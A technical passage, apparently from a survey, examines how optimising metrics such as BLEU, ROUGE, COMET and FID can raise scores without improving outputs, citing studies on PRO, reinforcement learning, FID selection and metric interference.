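MERT works for only a handful of weights, and by 2011 developers wanted to tune hundreds or thousands. Pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO) can handle that many because it treats tuning as a series of comparisons:

1. Translate the tuning sentences and keep a list of candidates for each.
2. For each sentence, draw 5,000 random pairs of candidates and discard those whose scores differ by 5 BLEU points or less.
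3. Keep the 50 pairs with the largest difference.
4. Train the weights to prefer the higher-scoring candidate in each pair. Then translate again and repeat, keeping the old candidates as well.

PRO scores single sentences, so it needs a smoothed BLEU, as MRT does. Its version, BLEU+1, adds one to both counts in each precision:

$$p_n = \frac{\text{matches}_n + 1}{\text{n-grams in output}_n + 1}.$$

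Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, traced a persistent fault in PRO partly to the BLEU+1 formula. Adding one to the matches amounts to assuming that the output and the reference share one more n-gram of each length. The reference would then have to be one word longer, but BLEU+1 leaves the brevity penalty unchanged, which makes it too weak relative to the precisions.

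Take the nine-word reference about the committee again, "the committee will vote on the plan on Friday", and two acceptable translations of different lengths:

| | "The committee will vote on this proposal this Friday" (9 words) | "The committee will vote Friday on the plan" (8 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-word runs matched | 2 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| BLEU | 0.467 | 0.456 |
| BLEU+1 | 0.537 | 0.543 |
| BLEU+1, reference counted as 10 words | 0.481 | 0.479 |

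BLEU slightly favours the longer translation, while BLEU+1 favours the shorter one. Smoothing raises the shorter translation's four-word precision from 1/5 to 2/6, a much larger relative increase than the longer one's, from 2/6 to 3/7. Counting the extra word in the reference puts the longer translation ahead again.

On three sets of Arabic tuning sentences, PRO's English output was 2% to 5% shorter than the references, while MERT's was within 0.5% of their length. Counting the extra word brought PRO's output to within about 1% and raised BLEU on new text by 0.20, 0.04 and 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

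Scoring sentences one at a time also caused part of the problem. In ordinary BLEU, a long translation of one sentence can make up for a short translation of another, but sentence-level scoring does not allow this. When Nakov and colleagues had PRO score each sentence as part of a larger collection, the translations were exactly the right length. They also used MIRA, another tuning algorithm that normally has no length problem, to optimise BLEU+1, and its output became too short as well. This suggests that the objective was mainly responsible, not PRO's way of optimising it.

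PRO's average sentence-level BLEU was higher than MERT's on all three tuning sets. The harm to ordinary BLEU was modest. On new text, PRO matched MERT on one test set, scored 0.5 points higher on another and 0.4 points lower on the third.

### Overlong negative examples

Adding one matters less when the counts are large, so Nakov and colleagues expected longer tuning sentences to reduce the length problem. In *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (2013), they tuned on the longer half of their Arabic tuning sentences. PRO's BLEU on new text dropped to 44.6, compared with 47.5 for MERT and 47.8 for MIRA.

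In the first round, the lower-scoring candidates in PRO's pairs were slightly shorter than the higher-scoring ones, so PRO learned to produce longer translations, but it overshot badly. By the third round, the lower-scoring candidates averaged 261 words, about five times the length of the references, and had a BLEU+1 of about 2 out of 100. PRO kept using these candidates because it selects pairs with the largest difference in score and never discarded them from its lists. Pairs that contrast a good translation with gibberish are little help in learning to choose between two plausible translations.

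The gibberish correctly scored almost nothing on BLEU+1, so it is not another case of nonsense that scores well, though it might look like one from the output alone. The system produced it because PRO had failed to raise the score.

Nakov and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the two algorithms' objectives. MIRA still reached 47.6 with PRO's sentence-level BLEU+1, while PRO fell to 21.4 with MIRA's objective, so in this case the algorithm was at fault. Discarding pairs whose lengths differed by more than five words raised PRO to 48.1, slightly above both rivals, without any change to BLEU+1.

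Even with a repair of this kind, PRO did not learn the right length as reliably as MERT. *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel, 2015) compared the ratio of English to source words in the tuning references with the ratio in the systems' output. The correlation was 0.98 for MERT and only 0.44 for PRO. PRO's translations were slightly too short after tuning on short sentences and too long after tuning on long ones.

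### Whether reinforcement learning uses the reward

The opposite mistake is to credit the metric for an improvement it did not cause. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that this may happen when reinforcement learning raises BLEU. They mainly studied REINFORCE, in which the system samples a word and the algorithm makes that word more likely in proportion to the reward. Because BLEU is never negative, the algorithm never directly makes a sampled word less likely, however bad the word is. The system also mostly samples words to which it already gives a high probability.

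A constant reward can make the system more confident without teaching it anything. Suppose it gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and receives a reward of 1 for either. With a step size of 1, the input to the softmax rises by 0.5 for the sampled word and falls by 0.5 for the other. Their probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. Each word was equally likely to be sampled, so the probabilities don't change on average, but the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.84. Choshen and colleagues call this the "peakiness effect".

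One test used a German-to-English translation system with a BLEU of 30.31. Training with BLEU as the reward raised this to 30.73, and the average entropy of the next-word predictions fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Training with a constant reward of 1 raised BLEU almost as much, to 30.72, so the gain of 0.42 is not evidence that the system learned from the BLEU reward.

Simulations with a vocabulary of 30,715 words and word fragments suggested why the system learned so little. In the simulations, training made the correct word the system's first choice within 100,000 steps only if that word had started as the second choice. In the real system, when the first choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

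Choshen and colleagues also proved that the usual form of minimum risk training (MRT) does not exactly maximise the expected reward, because it rescales the probabilities over the sampled candidates. In their example, three outputs have rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 and probabilities of $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and whatever remains. The expected reward is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\theta - \theta^2,$$

which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$, but MRT with two samples settles near 0.295. The expected reward is then 0.5605 instead of 0.5625, so the error is real but does little harm in this case.

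Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the reward matters when the system has something left to learn. They used BLEU rewards to train two German-to-English systems on a collection of talks. One had already learned from the same collection, and the other had learned from a different one. These are their BLEU scores on new sentences:

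| Training | Familiar text | New kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU as reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| MRT with five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On the new kind of text, the BLEU reward clearly helped and the constant reward did not. Subtracting the running average helped further because, as in MRT, it makes below-average translations less likely. Sharpening cannot explain these gains, because the constant reward sharpened the predictions more than any other method in the table without improving BLEU. It raised the probability of the most likely word by 115%, compared with 104% for MRT.

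All the gains were small on familiar text, which may explain why the reward made so little difference for Choshen and colleagues, who had also trained on the kind of text their system already knew. But Kiegeland and Kreutzer's constant reward gained only 0.01 points on such text, not 0.41, and they did not explain the difference. They had no human ratings, so their results show that reinforcement learning can optimise BLEU, but not how much the translations improved.

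Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues later attributed the reward's limited effect to the number of words the system can choose from at each step, in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (2022). When they cut the vocabulary to 1,000 word pieces, the average gain from reinforcement learning over four language pairs rose from 0.3 to 1.2 BLEU points, though the smaller vocabulary gave lower scores overall.

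They then kept a large vocabulary but replaced the network's output layer with a frozen one from BERT, in which related words have more similar vectors. The result beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about 1.5 BLEU points on average, and two professional annotators preferred it for all four language pairs. However, more than half of this advantage existed before reinforcement learning, which added about 0.65 points with the BERT layer and 0.2 without it. The human ratings compared only the two final systems, so they can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the better output layer.

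The same dispute has since come up for large language models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the benchmark during its earlier training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with only 3.8% for a Llama model. Another is that clipping, which limits how far each update can change the model, strengthens habits Qwen already had.

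*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation, arguing that clipping provides no useful learning signal under random rewards, that lower entropy alone does not guarantee better answers, and that models outside the Qwen family can also gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model on identical answers with identical random rewards and got different gains, so the result must depend partly on the model. The question remains open, but a control with random or constant rewards is worth running before attributing a gain to any reward.

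### How many images the estimate needs

For image generators, a training run can depend heavily on the number of images behind the Fréchet distance estimate. These are the full results of the queue-size experiment with pMF-B by Yang and colleagues, all measured on 50,000 images:

| Queue | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) | FDr6 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.31 | 254.6 | 13.70 |
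| None, one batch of 1,024 | 3.84 | 250.9 | 17.06 |
| 5,000 | 1.05 | 280.0 | 11.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 283.9 | 11.71 |
| 50,000 | 0.89 | 288.3 | 10.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 288.8 | 11.15 |
| 500,000 | 1.22 | 294.4 | 17.67 |

With a single batch, training on an estimate of FID made the actual FID worse. Yang and colleagues call such small estimates unstable, but they also have the systematic error described earlier, which averaging over many batches would not remove. To see how it affects training, suppose the real features have equal variance in all 2,048 directions, and the generated ones have the same mean but $s$ times the standard deviation. As a share of the real features' total variance, the true distance is $(1-s)^2$, which is zero at $s = 1$. The distance estimated from a batch of 1,024 images averages about

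$$1 + s^2 - 2\kappa s, \qquad \kappa \le 0.71.$$

This is lowest at $s = \kappa$, so an optimiser would favour a generator whose features vary at least 29% less than they should. The error is smaller for real features, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether it caused the worse FID. But the calculation shows how a perfect optimiser could make a generator worse by minimising a poor estimate of the right metric.

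The queue of 500,000 makes this error negligible, but its outdated features cause a different one. The current batch makes up only 0.2% of the queue, so the queue's mean may still be wrong after the generator has corrected its own. In that case, the gradient keeps pushing the generator in the same direction. Yang and colleagues attribute the worse results to these stale statistics.

### Checking the exact metric on fresh data

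Researchers can help separate these explanations by computing the metric before and after training, exactly as people use it for evaluation, on data that the optimiser has not used. For BLEU this means the ordinary score over a whole set of new sentences, and for FID the score on 50,000 new images from the finished generator.

If the exact score falls, the training has failed to optimise the metric, so bad output isn't evidence that the metric rewards bad output. If the score rises while people find the output worse, the metric is at fault. If the score and people's judgements both improve, a control reward can help show whether the metric caused the gain.

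| Case | Exact score on fresh data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| PRO with BLEU+1 | BLEU up to 0.65 below the corrected version | Faulty estimate of BLEU |
| PRO on long sentences | BLEU about 3 points below MERT | Faulty optimiser |
| REINFORCE, Choshen and colleagues | BLEU up 0.42, or 0.41 with a constant reward | Gain may not come from BLEU |
| MRT on a new kind of text | BLEU up 6.7, unchanged with a constant reward | BLEU reward works, effect on readers unknown |
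| Fréchet distance from one batch | FID worsens from 3.31 to 3.84 | Faulty estimate of FID |
| Fréchet distance, queue of 50,000 | FID improves to 0.89, FDr6 also improves | Successful optimisation |
| Fréchet distance, queue of 500,000 | FID improves to 1.22, FDr6 worsens | Stale estimate, and FID misses the damage |

Neither study reports the BLEU score before tuning, so PRO is compared with another way of tuning the same system. The comparison still shows that a higher BLEU score was possible. By the same check, the run at 100 times the usual learning rate does count against FID, because FID improved while the images became visibly worse.

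Both the optimiser and the metric contributed to the poor result with 500,000 features. This run had a worse FID and a worse FDr6 than any run with a smaller queue, so FID correctly ranked it last among the runs with a queue. The stale statistics explain why it did worse than the run with 50,000, since both used the same metric. But its FID was much better than the original generator's, while its FDr6 was worse. Nobody collected human ratings of these images, so the evidence against FID here comes from the other five feature networks.

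## Whether choosing models by score is enough to spoil a metric

Most researchers train generators on an objective other than FID and use FID only to choose between designs, settings and checkpoints. Barratt and Sharma warned that choosing models by Inception score also leads, though slowly, to models that exploit the Inception network, which FID uses too.

When developers choose models by FID, random variation distorts the scores only slightly. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, measured the FID of one face generator ten times with different random seeds and got an average of 5.30 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If a developer had 20 equally good checkpoints with this much random variation, the one with the lowest FID would beat the average by only about 0.07. The more serious worry is that researchers keep choosing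 designs that benefit from systematic faults in FID.

### Matching the predicted classes

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested how far FID can fall when only the choice of images changes. Their main example was StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so the Inception network labels these pictures by whatever else it detects, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. The features behind FID are one simple calculation away from those labels, so FID rises if the generated pictures have a different mix of labels from the real ones.

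Suppose one feature is 1 when a seat belt is visible and 0 otherwise, and that 10% of the real portraits show a seat belt but only 4% of the generated ones do. The means differ by 0.06 and the standard deviations by about 0.10, which gives a Fréchet distance of 0.014. Among 250,000 generated portraits, 10,000 show a seat belt. Keeping 5,000 of these and 45,000 of the others gives a set in which 10% show a seat belt, and the distance falls to zero without changing any face.

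The simpler of their experiments did this for all 1,000 categories:

1. Classify 50,000 real photographs and count how often each category is the top prediction.
2. Generate an image and classify it.
3. Keep the image if its category still has room, and otherwise discard it.
4. Continue until every category has as many generated images as real ones.

This lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets. In a stronger version, the researchers generated 250,000 candidates, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimise FID. They then drew 50,000 images, using the weights as probabilities. The generator itself stayed the same. They also measured the Fréchet distance with two networks that had not learned to classify ImageNet, SwAV and CLIP:

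| Dataset | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change with SwAV | Change with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −13% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −9% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −10% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −17% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −6% | −5% |

Despite these large reductions, random samples of the selected images did not look obviously better. Among the faces, images with the largest weights had visible flaws about as often as those with the smallest. Matching only a few top predicted categories lowered FID sharply.

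Some of the gain may be real, since a good generator should produce the right number of seat belts. The small improvements with SwAV and CLIP are compatible with this. However, the predicted categories for faces also include "oboe", and matching how often that label is predicted for images without oboes is not much of an improvement.

This selection is also much finer than choosing a model. Freely choosing 50,000 images out of 250,000 allows about 180,000 bits of selection, compared with 4.3 bits for picking the best of 20 checkpoints. The experiment therefore shows how far FID can fall without better images, but not that choosing models by FID would cause such a fall. That would require some designs to match the predicted categories better than others do.

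Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found one design whose FID seems to overstate the quality of its images. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses a network already trained to classify ImageNet. They compared it with StyleGAN2 on faces, at roughly equal FID and with similar variety. Projected FastGAN's faces were much more often distorted, and the Fréchet distance computed with CLIP features was about 40% lower for StyleGAN2. In a human study, Projected FastGAN's designers had already found that its faces tended to be worse and less varied than StyleGAN2's, despite its large gains in FID.

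The proposed explanation is that the discriminator passes on information about ImageNet categories, so the generator learns to reproduce them. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not test this directly, but it could plausibly distort selection. Researchers who keep the design with the lowest FID would favour ImageNet-trained components, even if none of them meant to exploit the metric.

### Published generators that beat real photographs

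FIDs from different papers are hard to compare. The same StyleGAN2 generator scored 5.30 with one software library's copy of the Inception network and 3.69 with another's. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by generating 50,000 images with each of many published ImageNet models and scoring them all the same way. Of the 23 published configurations they list, 13 had a lower FID than real validation photographs, which scored 1.68. The FDr6 of those 13 ranged from 3.04 to 10.92, while real photographs score 1.

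A generator could get an FID below 1.68 without exploiting the metric. It learned from the same training photographs that FID compares its images with, so it could reproduce quirks of the training set that the validation set lacks. But this advantage should also help in the other feature spaces, where nearly all the ratios are above 1 and many are above 5.

*TRIG* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also found a generator that matched real photographs on FID. RAR-XXL had an FID of 1.48, compared with 1.49 between two separate sets of real images. KID applies a different formula to the same Inception features. Multiplied by 1,000, it was 0.145 between the two real sets and 0.949 for the closest generator. The tie on FID therefore depends partly on the Fréchet formula, not only on Inception's features.

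Two of the models that Yang and colleagues evaluated show how little a good FID can reveal. RAE-XL builds up an image in 50 steps, while Drift-L needs a single pass. This is the version of Drift-L that generates a compressed code, which another network turns into a picture:

| | Real photographs | RAE-XL | Drift-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 1.68 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Inception-v3 ratio | 1 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
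| ConvNeXt-v2 ratio | 1 | 1.79 | 2.03 |
| DINOv2 ratio | 1 | 2.11 | 10.35 |
| MAE ratio | 1 | 3.30 | 6.51 |
| SigLIP2 ratio | 1 | 3.79 | 24.12 |
| CLIP ratio | 1 | 7.87 | 21.59 |
| FDr6 | 1 | 3.26 | 10.92 |

FID ranks Drift-L and RAE-XL ahead of real photographs, but FDr6 ranks them behind and puts Drift-L more than three times as far from the training set as RAE-XL. PixNerd-XL's FID of 2.10 is much worse than Drift-L's, but its FDr6 of 5.01 is less than half of Drift-L's.

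Drift-L's FID may be partly due to the same effect as Projected FastGAN's. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) introduced the method, which computes its training loss from the features of a separate network. In one experiment, fine-tuning that network to classify images lowered the generator's FID from 4.28 to 3.36, and the best model uses a network of this kind. A second version of Drift-L, which produces pixels directly, has a ratio of 0.73 with ConvNeXt-v2, another ImageNet classifier, and 26.49 with CLIP, the worst CLIP ratio of all 23. One would expect this pattern from a generator that mainly reproduces what classifiers respond to. The version in the table fits the pattern less well, since its ConvNeXt-v2 ratio is 2.03.

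RAE-XL may also have an unfair advantage. Yang and colleagues list it among the generators with "semantic distillation", meaning that they also draw on a pre-trained recognition network. If that network resembles one of the six used to compute FDr6, the average could overrate RAE-XL much as FID overrated Projected FastGAN.

### Guidance and truncation

Developers also choose how to sample from a finished generator. Many recent models use classifier-free guidance, in which the network makes one prediction $c$ for the requested category and another, $u$, without any category. The sampler then extrapolates from the second through the first:

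$$\text{guided prediction} = u + w\,(c - u).$$

At $w = 1$ the sampler uses the prediction for the category unchanged. A larger $w$ exaggerates whatever distinguishes the category, so the images become more typical and less varied.

The earlier example of two overlapping bell curves, centred on −1 and +1 with a variance of 2, shows what this does to the scores. Suppose a generator outputs −1 or +1 depending on the requested category, and 0 when there is no request. Guidance turns its outputs into $-w$ and $+w$:

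| Guidance $w$ | Inception score (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| 1.73 | 1.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 10.68 |

The Inception score keeps rising with more guidance, while the Fréchet distance falls and then rises again. A developer who tuned $w$ for the Fréchet distance would choose 1.73 and get a perfect score, although the generator would still produce only two different values.

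Truncation has a similar effect in GANs. The sampler redraws any of the generator's random input numbers that fall beyond a chosen limit. With a limit of 1, their standard deviation drops from 1 to 0.54, so the generator gets fewer unusual inputs and makes fewer unusual images. This usually raises the Inception score, but FID gets worse once the loss of variety outweighs the gain in quality.

Choosing $w$ or the truncation limit by FID therefore optimises FID, even though only a few numbers are tuned. Some of the published models apply guidance during only part of the sampling, which adds more settings to tune. All 23 configurations in the re-evaluation had a higher Inception score than real photographs, which score 232, and most had lower recall. These results fit a preference for typical images, but other parts of the design could have the same effect. Guidance during sampling probably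 does not explain Drift-L's high FDr6, because *A Unified View of Score-Based and Drifting Models* (2026) reports its FID of 1.53 at a guidance setting of 1.

Tuning can also hide which design is better. Barratt and Sharma cite a large 2017 comparison of GANs that found no clear winner once every design had enough computing time for tuning. A lower published FID may partly reflect a longer search for good settings.

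### Whether selection worked for a time

FID fell over the same years in which generated images plainly improved, so selection may have worked well until the scores came close to those of real photographs. The comparison by Xu and colleagues covers generators from 2019 to 2026. The table below lists those that set a new low for FID within that comparison, alongside CMMD, which uses CLIP features, and TRIG, a new measure of how realistic an image's texture is. Lower is better for all three:

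| Generator | FID | CMMD (×10⁻⁴) | TRIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep (2019) | 6.90 | 10.76 | 1.18 |
| ADM-G (2021) | 4.49 | 2.87 | 1.33 |
| StyleGAN-XL (2022) | 2.37 | 4.93 | 1.19 |
| DiT-XL/2 (2023) | 2.18 | 2.75 | 0.49 |
| VAR-d30 (2024) | 1.95 | 4.70 | 0.44 |
| RAR-XXL (2025) | 1.48 | 7.24 | 0.98 |

From 2019 to 2023, all three metrics improved overall. FID then kept falling while CMMD rose from 2.75 to 7.24, and RAR-XXL has twice DiT's texture distance. This looks like the slow drift that Barratt and Sharma predicted. But the pattern depends heavily on one generator, and CMMD may not be the right measure. VAR-d30 is further from real images than another generator, SiT-XL/2, when measured by CMMD, but closer when measured by the Fréchet distance with CLIP features in the re-evaluation by Yang and colleagues.

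That re-evaluation also gives some reason to think that selection by FID still works. Across the 23 configurations, the rank correlation between FID and FDr6 is 0.69, where 1 means identical order. It is 0.70 among the 13 configurations with a lower FID than real photographs (1.68) and 0.65 among the other ten, so FID does not suddenly become less informative below that value. Without the two versions of Drift-L, the overall correlation rises to 0.84. Within each of the pMF, iMF and JiT designs, larger versions always had both a lower FID and a lower FDr6.

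Kynkäänniemi and colleagues came to a similar view. They report that images generally look better when FID improves through a search over settings or other small changes, and that problems arise when researchers compare very different designs or training methods. Their evidence for the first claim is personal communication with people who had trained more than 10,000 generators, which is a lot of experience but not a controlled test.

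Direct evidence from human judges is limited and mixed. In *Distilling Specialized Orders for Visual Generation* (2025), 51 people compared a new generator with a baseline that had a worse FID, and preferred the new one in 64% of 1,071 judgments. In *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025), people could hardly distinguish faces made by a one-step generator from those made by the 79-pass model it had learned from, even though their FIDs differed. Xu and colleagues collected 4,800 judgments from 24 people about which images had more realistic texture. The correlation between FID and the resulting ranking was 0.467, in the wrong direction. However, the ranking covered only nine sources, and the researchers computed FID against 1,000 real images, far too few for a reliable estimate.

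Selecting models by FID seems to have kept improving images for most of this period, but FID is now a poor guide to which of two quite different leading designs is better. It is less clear that selection caused this. FID had its faults from the start, and they may just matter more now that the remaining differences between generators are small.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train a large pool of generators with different designs and settings, pick the one with the lowest FID from draws of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and repeat each draw many times. People would then rate images from the winners without knowing which generator made them. If selection is harmful, the ratings should level off or fall as the draws get larger, even while FID improves. If the ratings keep rising, that much selection hasn't spoiled the metric. The same people could rate each generator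 at several guidance settings, to show whether they prefer the setting with the best FID. The human study by Yang and colleagues can't show this, because it used only the settings with the best FID.

To test whether years of selecting models by FID have made it less reliable, people would need to rate the successive FID record-holders side by side, together with rejected designs from the same years. If FID's rankings matched human ratings for the early generators but not for recent ones with equally large differences in quality, that would be good evidence that selection had spoiled the metric.

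## How to tell a real gain from a gain in the score alone

Calculating the exact metric on fresh data shows whether an optimiser raised the score, but not whether the outputs improved. The most direct way to check that is to ask people to compare outputs from before and after optimisation, without telling them which is which.

### Asking people

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, ran such a test for English to French. They trained eight networks on likelihood and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The reward was GLEU, a relative of BLEU for single sentences. It counts matching runs of one to four words as a share of the runs in the output and of those in the reference, and takes the lower figure. People fluent in both languages then rated translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The neural translations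 came from all eight networks combined:

| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood training only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

Reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 0.81 but did not raise human ratings. Wu and colleagues give three possible reasons: 500 sentences may be too few to show a difference, the BLEU gain may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value in a translation.

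All three explanations predict the same result, so the test doesn't show which is right. Whether it could have detected a real gain depends on how much the ratings varied. Between the phrase-based system and the first neural one, the rating rose by about 0.18 per BLEU point. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU points would raise the rating by roughly 0.14. If the difference between the two neural systems' ratings varied from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error would be about 0.09, and the test should have detected a gain of 0.14. With a standard deviation of 2, the margin would be 0.18, and the test could easily have missed it. The rate of 0.18 is also doubtful, because it comes from comparing two very different kinds of system.

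A better test would use more sentences and add a system that gained 0.81 BLEU another way, such as from more training data. If people noticed that improvement but not the one from reinforcement learning, the problem would probably be BLEU. Wu and colleagues instead left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's own, much larger data.

The size of the BLEU gain also depended on the baseline. On the development set, reinforcement learning raised BLEU by 1.7 points (30.3 to 32.0) when the system used a plain search for the most probable translation. When the search was tuned to correct for length and untranslated words, the gain was only 0.8 points (31.4 to 32.2). More than half of the 1.7-point gain was therefore available without training on BLEU.

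Many human evaluations are too small to detect modest improvements. If people really prefer the new system 60% of the time, a test needs about 190 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the test needs about 780.

Even a modest sample is sometimes enough to tell a real gain from a gain in the score alone. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used ROUGE to train a system that summarises news articles. ROUGE measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both summaries, even with other words in between.

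The system wrote one summary by sampling words and another by always taking the most probable word. If the sampled summary had the higher ROUGE-L, the algorithm made it more likely, and otherwise less likely. Another version mixed this training with likelihood training. Five people then rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
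|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised all three ROUGE scores and lowered readability by 2.58 points. The summaries often ended in fragments. One, about a Formula 1 race, ends with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood-trained system's summary of the same article scored 41.6. Stray words like these can still match the reference, and ROUGE does not penalise an unfinished sentence.

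Mixing in likelihood training prevented the damage, as it did for BLEURT and the hotel reviews. The mixed version got the best ratings, but its summary of the race contains a claim that isn't in the article, that Button was someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". The raters scored readability and relevance, not accuracy.

Later researchers took the ratings into account. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) excluded the ROUGE-only model's scores from its comparison because the model's summaries were hard to read. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that ROUGE's faults probably get worse when it is used as both the reward and the evaluation metric.

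### Whether a second metric is enough

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often check an optimised system with a metric that they did not optimise. This check would have missed the problem with the summaries, whose ROUGE-2 score rose by 0.94 points while their readability fell sharply. ROUGE-2 was not used in training, but it measures much the same thing as ROUGE-L, which was.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied this problem in translation. They call it metric interference, meaning that the same metric, or a related one, influences a system's output and then evaluates it. Their main test used Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation. For each sentence, it produced 20 candidates, and the researchers chose among them by MBR decoding with different metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable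 next word at every step. These are some of the results for English to Chinese:

| Decoding | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |
| MBR with BLEU | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |

Choosing translations with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points. According to an earlier study cited by Pombal and colleagues, a gap that size between ordinary systems would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. But BLEU fell by more than four points and BLEURT fell slightly, while MetricX improved. The result would therefore pass a check with MetricX but fail one with BLEU.

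The drop in BLEU doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because BLEU also penalises harmless changes of wording, as the Japanese translations from the system trained on BLEURT showed. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that word-matching metrics may be biased against translations selected with a neural metric. English to Chinese was also the most extreme of the four directions they tested. In the other three, selecting translations with either COMET or BLEURT raised both scores, while BLEU still fell.

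To find the source of the disagreement, they used COMET and chrF, which matches short runs of characters, to compare two improvements sentence by sentence. One was an ordinary improvement from making the model ten times larger, and the other came from choosing translations with COMET. With the larger model, the two metrics moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. With COMET selection, the metrics still agreed for about 63%, but for about 33% COMET rose while chrF fell. Even when chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average. The opposite overall results therefore came from a minority of sentences.

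Choosing translations with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in a similar way, though less strongly. Both metrics are neural networks trained on similar human ratings, and their scores for individual translations correlated at 0.75. A related metric's scores may be less inflated than those of the metric used to choose the translations, but they are not an independent check. The same distortion appeared when Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human ratings from WMT's 2024 competition, so COMET was not simply detecting improvements that chrF missed.

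Language models used as judges had the same problem. In Chinese-to-English translation, using Prometheus 2 to choose translations raised the average Prometheus 2 rating from 3.54 to 4.06, but the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

Filtering training data with a metric generally had milder effects. Pombal and colleagues trained a small language model on 80,000 examples, selected from a pool of 10 million either at random or with one of three metrics. For English to Chinese, filtering with CometKiwi, which needs no reference translation, raised BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2 and improved every other score. When word-matching and neural metrics agree like this, the gain is probably real. But on each of the three metrics, the model trained on data selected with that metric scored best, so the scores can't show which filter is best.

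English to German was an exception. Compared with random data, filtering with a version of XCOMET, another relative of COMET, raised XCOMET from 62.3 to 64.9 but lowered BLEU from 21.0 to 16.2 and COMET from 69.3 to 65.5. Using a metric indirectly can therefore still produce a misleading gain.

### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust, that requires no human ratings:

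1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET to choose its output.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a regression model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 small decision trees.
4. For the system that did use COMET, calculate the other scores and report the predicted COMET score instead of the actual one.

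Suppose ordinary translations with a certain combination of scores on other metrics average 86 on COMET. If a translation chosen with COMET has the same other scores but a COMET score of 88, the correction replaces 88 with roughly 86. It would make the same change even if the translation really were better in a way only COMET could detect. If the selection also inflated the other scores, part of the inflation would remain.

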